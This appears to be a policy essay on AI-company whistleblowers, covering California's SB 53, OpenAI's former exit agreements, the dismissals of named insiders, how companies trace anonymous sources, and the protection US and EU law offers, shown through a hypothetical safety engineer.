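California has gone further than Congress, and its laws have a possible link to insiders who signed a letter together, some by name and some not. In June 2025, a group of experts that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which cites the Right to Warn letter. Three months later, Newsom signed SB 53, a law on frontier AI that includes protections for whistleblowers. It is tempting to draw a line from the letter to the report and from the report to the law, but the dates do not support it:

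| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | State Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047, an AI safety bill that already protects whistleblowers |
| June 2024 | Thirteen current and former employees publish the Right to Warn letter |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and turns to experts for advice |
| February 2025 | Wiener puts whistleblower protections into SB 53 |
| March 2025 | The experts publish a draft of their report |
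| June 2025 | They publish the final version |
| July 2025 | Wiener adds rules on transparency to SB 53, drawing on the report |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |

Wiener was already proposing to protect AI whistleblowers four months before the letter, and he put the protections into SB 53 before the experts had published even a draft of their report. The report contributed to the law's transparency rules, which were added later, but it was not the reason the law included whistleblower protections.

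The letter may have more subtly influenced how officials thought about those provisions. Its signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while many AI risks break no law. The experts made a similar point, that a company could ignore its own safety rules without doing anything illegal, and suggested that legislators consider broader protection. They cited the letter, but they had other sources for this point, which lawyers could also have reached on their own, so they might have written the same thing without it.

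Named insiders had already tried to influence California directly and failed. In August 2024, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had signed the letter by name, publicly urged the state to adopt SB 1047. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies then asked Newsom to sign it, while companies, investors and members of Congress lobbied him against it. He vetoed the bill. The veto led him to seek the experts' advice, so the insiders' campaign may have helped indirectly by making it awkward for him to do nothing afterward.

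The same month as the veto, Saunders and Helen Toner testified at a Senate hearing on insiders' views of AI. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee and Hawley was its senior Republican. A year later, the two senators introduced the bill on testing advanced AI that they were still promoting in September 2026. They had heard named insiders testify under oath before writing it, so the evidence linking insiders to the bill's text is stronger than any in Coxon's case. But they had also held several other hearings on AI by then, and those witnesses included company executives and academics.

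California enacted two more AI safety laws at about the time Coxon resigned. According to LaCasse, SB 813 will have the state designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, when Coxon was still training models, so his resignation did not prompt them.

### What would settle the question

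Drafts of the bill would be the most useful evidence on the Senate talks. If the July version already let the government block a model's release, Coxon had nothing to do with that power. If the power first appeared between September 8 and 11, he might have influenced it, although OpenAI was lobbying during the same days. Historians may wait a long time to find out, because the Senate usually keeps committee records closed for at least 20 years and senators own their personal papers. A reporter could learn something sooner by asking Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar separately, and on the record, what they had agreed by September 7.

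Researchers could also compare many cases by counting how many members of Congress co-sponsored AI safety bills in the two weeks before and after every major resignation, anonymous story and AI incident since 2023. Congress publishes the date of each co-sponsorship. They should record hearings and formal questions to companies separately from posts on X. The comparison would work best for events in quiet periods. So much happened in September 2026 that researchers would learn very little from that month.

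Only an experiment could isolate the effect of naming the source. A former safety researcher willing to be identified could offer US state legislators a private briefing. Half of the invitations, chosen at random, would give the researcher's name, and the rest would say only "a former safety researcher at a leading AI company." Both descriptions would be true, and every legislator who accepted would get the same briefing. If 10% accepted the unnamed invitation and 15% the named one, the experimenters would need about 690 legislators in each group, out of about 7,400 nationwide, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could then track which legislators in each group questioned a company or sponsored or cosponsored a bill in the next session.

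## What speaking has cost named and unnamed insiders

Insiders have to weigh any influence they might gain by speaking against the harm it could do them. Some harms are documented, such as dismissal, while others were feared and may never have happened. Those fears matter because they keep people quiet, but they aren't evidence of what companies have done to those who spoke.

### OpenAI's exit papers

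The best-documented threat to named critics was in the papers that OpenAI gave departing staff until May 2024. OpenAI, like most startups, paid its staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes the employee's own) over time. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, a Vox story published on May 17, Piper (2024) revealed that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement after signing, could lose all their vested equity.

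Five days later, Vox published some of the documents. A separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested equity, but in two cases the papers expired after seven days. OpenAI resisted when those employees asked for more time to consult a lawyer. "We're just doing things by the book," a representative told one of them. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual."

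Most of the departing employees gave in. When one refused and found a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him he might never be able to sell it. OpenAI's shares weren't publicly traded, so employees could usually sell them only at occasional sales the company organized. OpenAI could have made a critic's equity nearly useless to him by shutting him out of those sales, and still truthfully said it had never taken back anyone's equity.

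### What Kokotajlo stood to lose

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 without signing away his right to criticize the company, which put his vested equity at risk. The equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Kokotajlo estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He still couldn't reveal OpenAI's secrets, because he was bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

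When Piper's story appeared, Kokotajlo believed the money was gone. OpenAI told Piper that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't if people refused to sign. Sam Altman apologized for the provision the next day and said he hadn't known about it. Vox then found his signature on incorporation papers from April 2023 that gave the company broad power over former employees' equity. The signature doesn't prove that he knew, since chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, but it made his apology less convincing.

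On May 22, OpenAI told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from those they had already signed, unless the clauses were mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI wrote to former staff the next day that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. The company was vaguer about share sales, saying only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it didn't expect this to change.

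Kokotajlo apparently kept his equity. The documented harm was to other people, who had agreed to keep quiet because they believed the threat of losing theirs. He also owed a good deal to anonymous sources. His public refusal showed that someone had taken the threat seriously, but the papers that unnamed former employees gave Vox made the threat impossible to deny.

### What Coxon gave up

Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested equity when he left Anthropic. He told Axios that he left after four months, and that staff must stay six before any of their equity vests. He hasn't said publicly how much his would have been worth.

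Coxon would have lost the Anthropic shares even if he had left quietly, so they were a cost of resigning rather than of speaking. Kokotajlo, by contrast, was leaving anyway and could have kept all his equity by promising silence. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who backed Coxon publicly and stayed at Anthropic, didn't have to give up any shares. Still, Coxon could have waited two months, collected some equity and then posted the same thread. Axios contrasted him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and had presumably collected theirs.

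Coxon still has his OpenAI equity, which could give the company leverage over him if it can still decide which former employees may sell. OpenAI has restructured since 2024, so the terms Vox published may no longer apply, and there is no public sign that the company has threatened him.

### Finding another job

Several of OpenAI's best-known critics found good jobs quickly. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of his resignation post. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who signed the Right to Warn letter, also went to Anthropic. Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts.

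These people had rare skills in a field where companies compete fiercely for researchers, and a rival may even welcome one of OpenAI's critics. A recruiter or a contractor who spoke out might have a much harder time finding another job. An engineer on an H-1B, a common US visa for skilled workers, generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. The news is also less likely to cover people who gave up after a year of looking for work than people who joined Anthropic.

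Coxon may have fewer options than Leike did. He criticized both companies he had worked for, and the limit he proposes on training new models would reduce demand for his own specialty.

The publicity will also last. An employer who looks Coxon up in ten years will find the thread, along with Ben Goertzel's attack on his politics and motives. This may help someone who wants a public career, as Coxon told *Time* he did, but it could be a burden to an engineer who wants to go back to ordinary work. Being named can't be undone, whereas an anonymous source can still choose to come forward later, as Frances Haugen did.

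### How a company works out who talked

Unnamed sources avoid these consequences only while the company doesn't know who they are. Companies can narrow the search by asking who knew the published facts, looking for distinctive wording, and checking records of who opened a file.

Suppose that 40 people saw a memo about shortening a safety test. A newspaper describes the memo and adds that its source attended the meeting where managers discussed it and had also worked on tests of the previous model. Of the 40 people, 12 attended the meeting and 10 had worked on the earlier tests.

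| What the company knows about the source | People who fit |
|---|---|
| Saw the memo | 40 |
| Saw the memo and attended the meeting | 12 |
| Saw the memo and worked on the earlier tests | 10 |
| Saw the memo, attended the meeting and worked on the earlier tests | 3 |

Ten of the 40 people had worked on the earlier tests. If attending the meeting was unrelated to that work, about a quarter of the 12 people at the meeting, or three, would fit both details. Either detail alone would have left at least ten people, so an editor who checked the details one at a time might have thought both were safe to print.

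Quoting a leaked message exactly can also expose the source. Elon Musk has said that Tesla once caught a leaker by sending employees emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences. Two choices at each of ten gaps give 1,024 versions, enough for everyone in a large department to get a different one. A reporter can protect the source by paraphrasing, but readers then have less to check.

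OpenAI has reportedly automated part of its search for leakers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which summarizes a story from The Information. The security team gives a news article to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. ChatGPT then suggests files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. This account comes from one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. Comparing a story with internal records used to take an investigator a lot of time, but if the search takes minutes, a company can investigate minor stories that it would once have ignored.

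Access records do little to identify a source when hundreds of people had access, but fewer people appear in those records as OpenAI restricts sensitive work to keep out spies. The security improvements that some of its employees have asked for would therefore also make anonymous sources easier to find.

### Leak charges and dismissals

The dispute over Leopold Aschenbrenner shows how hard it can be to tell a leak investigation from retaliation. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team that Leike helped lead, in April 2024 and accused him of leaking. The blog post *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* summarizes his account. He said he had declined to sign the employees' letter demanding that the board resign, and had written a memo about what he considered terrible cybersecurity. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. According to him, OpenAI reprimanded him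 for that and then looked for a reason to fire him. He also said that the information he was accused of leaking wasn't secret, and that sharing it was normal at the company.

The post warns that this is only his side. OpenAI later told the *New York Times* that his security concerns had not led to his departure. Aschenbrenner has said the company told him that it fired him, rather than giving him a warning, because of the memo. If so, both explanations could be partly right, since the alleged leak could have prompted the punishment and the memo could have made it harsher. The accounts of the five people who told Reuters in 2026 about years of ignored security warnings make his security complaint more plausible, but they don't show why he lost his job.

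He recovered quickly, at least financially. He started an investment fund that was managing more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025.

In February 2025, Meta told The Verge that it had dismissed roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to dismiss more. It didn't name them or say what each had shared, so outsiders can't tell whether any were trying to expose a danger.

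OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in the fall of 2026 is better documented, though just as disputed. The company based its charge against them on an internal investigation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three later described what OpenAI had told them, in posts that Huo and Forlini reported:

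| Who | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organizations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared any |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for work and had asked IT to remove it |

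Korbak said he got no details and nothing in writing, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. It told Huo each of the three had broken its rules more than once. In a memo to staff, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

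OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish personnel records, but it could still accept Balesni's invitation to write to the three directly with any specific concerns. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated others who did the same things. If several employees had kept access to an old inbox and only Wang lost her job over it, her account would look much stronger.

Korbak and Balesni probably did not lose their jobs for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, which OpenAI itself endorsed. If OpenAI did punish them for their safety work, the more likely reason is their contact with outside researchers, some of which was part of their duties.

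Going public afterward at least brought them support. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. If a company quietly fires an anonymous source, that person can't get this kind of help without coming forward.

### When the wrong person comes under suspicion

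Anonymous sources can also harm their colleagues. In the memo example, at least two of the three remaining candidates are innocent, and all three are if the source only heard about the memo from someone who had seen it. If there is a 25% chance of that, a company that fired one of the three at random would have a 75% chance of firing an innocent person. Checking who opened the file wouldn't help if all three had opened it for work.

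A company that suspects the wrong people of being an anonymous source can harm them without firing them. It might take them off a sensitive project or leave them out of meetings, and they may never learn why. The source could clear them by confessing, but would then lose the anonymity that made it possible to talk. Someone who speaks publicly spares colleagues most of this suspicion, though the company may still wonder who helped.

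Innocent suspects are hard to find in public records, since even the company may not know it has the wrong person. The October dismissals may include an example. Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. If they are telling the truth, someone else talked to The Information, and the three had to defend themselves in public over that person's leak. However, OpenAI hasn't publicly said that it fired them over the story. Wang wrote that people at the company were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit the three.

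### People who objected only inside the company

An employee who wants to avoid both publicity and a leak investigation can object internally. Ryan Beiermeister, one of OpenAI's top safety executives, opposed "adult mode," the company's plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026 after a leave of absence, according to *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*, a *Wall Street Journal* story in The Currency.

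OpenAI told Beiermeister that the reason for her departure was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false." The company said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

Sayidali and colleagues stress that OpenAI fired an executive within weeks of her objections to adult mode, which included concerns about child safety, but they accept that almost nobody could prove retaliation. Timing alone is weak evidence. If 60 executives at various companies object to a product in one year, and 10% of executives leave each year for unrelated reasons, about one of the 60 would coincidentally leave within two months of objecting. Better evidence would include when her colleague complained, who investigated, and whether other executives who opposed adult mode kept their jobs.

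Whichever side is right, Beiermeister lost her job, and the public now associates her name with an accusation she denies. Unnamed people told the *Journal* about the dismissal, so she ended up in the news even though she had kept her objections inside the company. Aschenbrenner had also taken his security concerns to his company's board. People who resign before they speak have an advantage, since the company can no longer fire them.

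### Paying now or worrying for years

Named insiders usually know much of what they may lose before they speak. Coxon could look up when his shares would vest, and Kokotajlo had papers setting out what he might lose. Some consequences come later, such as a lawsuit or a job offer that never arrives, but insiders have often made their largest financial decision by the day they leave.

An unnamed employee may suffer no consequences. If OpenAI ever identified the people who told the *Washington Post* about the GPT-4o tests, the public hasn't heard about it. But sources who stay at the company still risk being identified. To use an invented figure, a 2% chance of exposure each month would add up to a 22% chance after one year and 38% after two. The real monthly risk is probably highest in the weeks after a story, when the company is looking hardest, and then falls.

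An anonymous source's risk of being identified can rise again years later, because companies keep old messages and access records that a better search tool may be able to match to the leak. The risk also grows when a source talks repeatedly, since the company can compare who had access to each leaked document. Forty people may have seen one leaked memo and sixty another, but only four may have seen both. Continuing access makes current employees valuable to reporters, but sharing what they learn over time can make them easier to identify.

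Resigning quietly reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. A former employee has no job to lose, but may still hold shares and owe the company confidentiality. Whether the law would protect them depends on what they disclosed and to whom.

### Why these cases can't give a rate of retaliation

Counting the people in these stories can't show how often AI companies punish insiders, because researchers don't know how many people spoke or how many of them suffered because of it. Nobody has counted the employees who talked to a reporter without getting caught, or who objected in a meeting and were thanked for it.

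A dismissal is also much more newsworthy than an employee raising concerns and keeping their job. Suppose that 200 employees raise concerns and their companies retaliate against 10 of them, or 5%. If reporters hear about 6 of those 10 but only 4 of the other 190, then 6 of the 10 public cases involve retaliation. Someone who counted only the public cases would wrongly conclude that retaliation was the usual result.

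Other gaps in the public record make retaliation look rarer than it is. Before May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers could stop former employees from describing how the company had treated them. The roughly 20 people whom Meta dismissed never became individual public cases, and employees who miss a promotion after criticizing a launch may not know why. The attention that dismissals get has the opposite effect, and it is impossible to tell from public cases which effect is larger.

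The cases also can't show whether it is safer to be named. Most of the famous named critics had already resigned when they spoke out, while most of the people known to have been dismissed hadn't yet gone public. Cases involving unnamed sources come to light mainly when something goes wrong for the source.

Companies could supply much of the missing evidence. OpenAI could publish how many people used its hotline each year and how many of the users it could identify left within twelve months. For comparison, it could publish the departure rate for similar staff who hadn't raised a concern. An independent group could also survey current and former employees anonymously. It would have to ask everyone what they had reported and what happened next, including people whose managers listened and changed the plan.

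## What the law protects, by channel and by name

When an AI company punishes an insider for speaking out, the insider's protection under US law depends mostly on whom they told and what they disclosed. The law rarely treats named and unnamed insiders differently.

Suppose that Maria Lopez, the imaginary safety engineer, has a memo showing that her company cut testing of its new model from six weeks to nine days. She works in California for one of the largest AI companies, helps run the tests, and knows that the company has publicly promised at least four weeks of testing before any release. She has four choices:

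| What Lopez does with the memo | Does California's AI law protect her from retaliation? | Is she immune from trade secrets claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends it to the state attorney general or a federal agency | Yes | Yes, if she does so in confidence to report a suspected violation of law |
| Submits it through the company's anonymous hotline | Probably | The question hardly arises, since the memo stays inside the company |
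| Gives it to a reporter who withholds her name | No | No |
| Publishes it under her own name | No | No |

The last two rows are identical. Withholding her name may stop the company from finding her, but it gives her no extra rights if she is found.

### Telling a regulator

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for making a disclosure to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a boss, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. They also may not enforce a contract that prevents such a disclosure.

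Lopez must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A memo about a test schedule would seldom show all of this.

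The second ground is that the company has broken SB 53's rules, which is much easier to show. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If Lopez's company promised four weeks of testing in its framework but tested for nine days, it broke the law, and she doesn't have to show that anyone was in danger. If the framework didn't mention a testing time, she would probably have to rely on the first ground. A company can therefore narrow its employees' protection by writing a vaguer framework.

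If the company fires Lopez, she has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. This helps her because the company in a retaliation case usually holds most of the evidence about its reasons. She can also ask a court for a temporary order against the retaliation, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. But staying anonymous can make her case harder to prove, because the company can't have fired her for reporting if it didn't know she had.

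The memo may also contain trade secrets. Section 1833(b), in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, gives people immunity under federal and state trade secrets law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers disclosure in a court filing under seal. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity, but it doesn't excuse breaking into a file to get the secret. Nor does it cover disclosures that only report dangerous but legal conduct. SB 53 narrowed this gap for the largest AI companies by making it illegal for them to violate their own safety frameworks.

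Lopez could also go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if the company had told investors that it always tests for four weeks. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), anyone can send a tip anonymously, but an anonymous tipster who wants a reward needs a lawyer to submit it. The reward is 10% to 30% of the money collected, if the penalties exceed $1 million. The SEC can't promise complete secrecy, since it may have to produce documents in court that identify the whistleblower. It has no power over a safety problem that doesn't involve a possible violation of securities law.

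The public may learn little from a report to any of these officials. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, although the attorney general can pass them to legislators, the governor and other agencies. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary without names.

### Using the company's hotline

SB 53 requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting process, which is only part of what the Right to Warn signers asked for. Each month, the company must update the person who reported a concern on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with directors and officers, except anyone the report accuses.

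This may be too slow for Lopez. Nine days of testing would be over before the first monthly update, and the company could release the model before its directors heard about the problem. SB 53 also doesn't explicitly list the hotline among the recipients it protects. Whoever reads the reports would probably count as someone with authority over Lopez or as a covered colleague who can investigate. If an outside firm ran the hotline, the company's lawyers might argue that its staff are neither.

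Securities law makes it safer for Lopez to report internally first if she then tells the SEC within 120 days, because the SEC treats her tip as having arrived on the day she told the company. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main law against retaliation for SEC tips, protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), so its staff have had that protection since then at the latest.

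### Giving the memo to a reporter

Lopez loses almost all of this protection if she gives the memo to a reporter instead. SB 53 doesn't list journalists as recipients, and neither does the trade secrets immunity. The company could fire her and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, and perhaps for misusing a trade secret.

Prosecution is less likely. Stealing a trade secret can bring up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the person intended to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. That would be hard to prove against an engineer who wanted the public to know about a skipped test, and easier against one who took the memo to a rival company.

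Lopez can also lose a reward by talking to the press first. The SEC pays only for information that people provide voluntarily, meaning before an official asks them about the subject. If her story prompts an investigation and the SEC contacts her before she has filed a tip, she may no longer qualify.

### What a reporter can promise

If a reporter promises to withhold Lopez's name and the newspaper prints it anyway, Lopez may be able to sue. Dan Cohen, a political consultant in Minnesota, lost his job in 1982 after editors at two newspapers overrode their reporters' promises and printed his name. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bar his claim, and he eventually won $200,000.

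A reporter can also refuse to identify Lopez in court. Nearly every state gives journalists some protection, through a shield law or court decisions. California's is among the strongest. The state constitution prevents judges from holding reporters in contempt for refusing to name a source. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), Apple wanted to know who had leaked details of an unreleased product to two websites. A state appeals court refused to let Apple get the names from the sites or from an email provider. An AI company looking for the source of a leaked memo would face the same obstacle in California's courts.

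Reporters have less protection in federal court. The Supreme Court ruled in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from testifying to a grand jury. Congress has never passed a general shield law, though the House unanimously passed one, the PRESS Act, in January 2024. In civil cases, most federal appeals courts recognize a limited privilege, which a judge can override if a company badly needs the source's name and can't get it elsewhere. An AI company suing over trade secrets could choose federal court partly for this reason.

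The Justice Department has also become more willing to seek reporters' records. In April 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew a policy that had barred prosecutors, with few exceptions, from using subpoenas, court orders or search warrants to get information about newsgathering. The rules that replaced it that May allow prosecutors to use them again, though they should try other sources first, keep their requests narrow and generally notify the news organization. In January 2026, FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, while investigating a government contractor over classified documents.

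An AI employee's risk depends on what the employee discloses as well as who receives it. Federal prosecutors would probably take little interest in a memo about test schedules, but they might take much more in one about a model that the Pentagon uses for classified work.

None of these rules stops a company from searching its own email and access records, which is the more likely way for it to find Lopez. A reporter can honestly promise to keep her name secret, even under threat of jail, but not that nobody will work it out.

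### Publishing under her own name

If Lopez posts the memo on X under her own name, she has no more protection than an unnamed source, and the company already knows who she is. If she reported to the attorney general first, SB 53 would protect her for the report, but the company could still punish her for the post.

She would be much safer if she resigned and called the company reckless without publishing the memo. The company might still sue if she had signed a non-disparagement agreement, because SB 53 overrides contracts only where they block the reports it protects.

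Testifying is somewhat safer than posting online. According to the California Legislature's summary of existing law, the state's general whistleblower statute protects employees who testify at a public body's hearing if they have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a violation of law. But a witness who only predicts a catastrophe isn't disclosing a violation of law.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, protects some people who go public, and it has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. Suppose Lopez worked in the company's Dublin office. Article 15 would protect her for publishing the memo if she had already reported the breach to the authorities and they had not taken appropriate action by the deadline, normally three months and at most six.

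Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, an insider can publish at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also do so if telling the authorities would probably bring retaliation or achieve nothing, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence. The Directive overrides trade secrets claims if she reasonably believed she had to disclose the secret to reveal the breach. People who publish anonymously get the same protection if the company later identifies them.

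These conditions protect someone with a document much better than someone with a forecast, because the Directive covers only breaches of EU law. The AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models, so a drastically shortened test might be a breach, though the Act doesn't set a minimum number of days. Coxon didn't allege any violation of law, so his thread probably wouldn't have qualified for protection in Europe either.

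### Whom SB 53 leaves out

A "covered employee" under SB 53 is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Lopez clearly qualifies, but a researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, might not. An engineer who notices that too many people can open a sensitive file might not qualify either.

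Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the law had narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, was disappointed with the law but credited legislators with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell employees about their rights.

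SB 53 preserves other employees' right under the general statute to report violations, including violations of SB 53 itself. If a salesperson found Lopez's memo on a shared drive and sent it to the attorney general, that statute should protect them too, because the company had broken its published promise. The salesperson would lack protection only if the company's conduct was dangerous but legal.

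Contractors have a stronger complaint, because SB 53 refers only to employees. Companies often hire outsiders to test models, and some of the people who told the *Financial Times* about OpenAI's shortened tests in 2025 were reportedly outside testers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that covering contractors could improve accountability, but warned that companies might need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements. That seems a modest burden for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

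Critics also object to the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Sayidali and colleagues write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above it. This is a little unfair, since an employee who reports that a company broke its framework doesn't have to meet the threshold, but they have a good point about risks that no framework mentions. They imagine an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that person. In California, a covered employee would have needed reasonable cause to expect catastrophic damage or to think that OpenAI had broken SB 53. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, and the exception Sayidali and colleagues mention is New York.

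### The bill in Congress

Senator Grassley's bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would remove the threshold. He introduced it on May 15, 2025, with five other sponsors from both parties, including Amy Klobuchar and Josh Hawley. It would protect current and former employees who disclose a violation of law or a failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Federal employees have had similar protection for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe before speaking.

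The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labor committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to that committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons tried a faster route by proposing nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress usually passes the defense bill in December, so it may decide on the amendment soon.

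The bill covers only reports inside the company and to outside authorities, so even if it passes, Lopez couldn't safely give her memo to a newspaper. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to also protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious, a standard close to the European rule.

A federal law could also take protections away. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June that would override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so if Congress passed a broad version without whistleblower protections, Lopez could have less protection than she does now.

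### Keeping technical secrets out of the press

Reasonable arguments support protecting people who go to officials but not people who go to newspapers. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) praises the trade secrets immunity because it relies on intermediaries who must keep secrets. Lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, and agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration already handle companies' confidential data. These intermediaries can investigate before anyone makes a public accusation, and a company that did nothing wrong doesn't lose its secrets to competitors.

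Some AI secrets could also help people cause harm. If Lopez's memo listed the questions that got a model to explain how to make a pathogen, a newspaper that printed it would show readers how to get the same explanation. Bommasani and colleagues recommend warning whoever can fix a specific vulnerability before disclosing it more widely, as computer security researchers do. They think companies can safely publish general information about risks, especially if the same problem has already appeared in other models.

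The confidential route is weak because outsiders can't tell whether officials did anything. An attorney general could ignore Lopez's report, or lack the staff to understand it, and the public might see it only as part of a total in an annual summary. Katyal, whose main concern was discriminatory algorithms, accepts that even an investigator with the source code may be unable to tell how a system behaves without running it. An understaffed agency might therefore learn less from a confidential file than newspaper readers would from one sentence about a shortened test.

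The argument for secrecy is also much stronger for some parts of a document than for others. The number of days a company spent on testing wouldn't help a terrorist, and it wouldn't help a competitor much. A reporter could print that number and leave out the dangerous questions. But US law doesn't distinguish between the two for Lopez, who could lose her job for handing over either.
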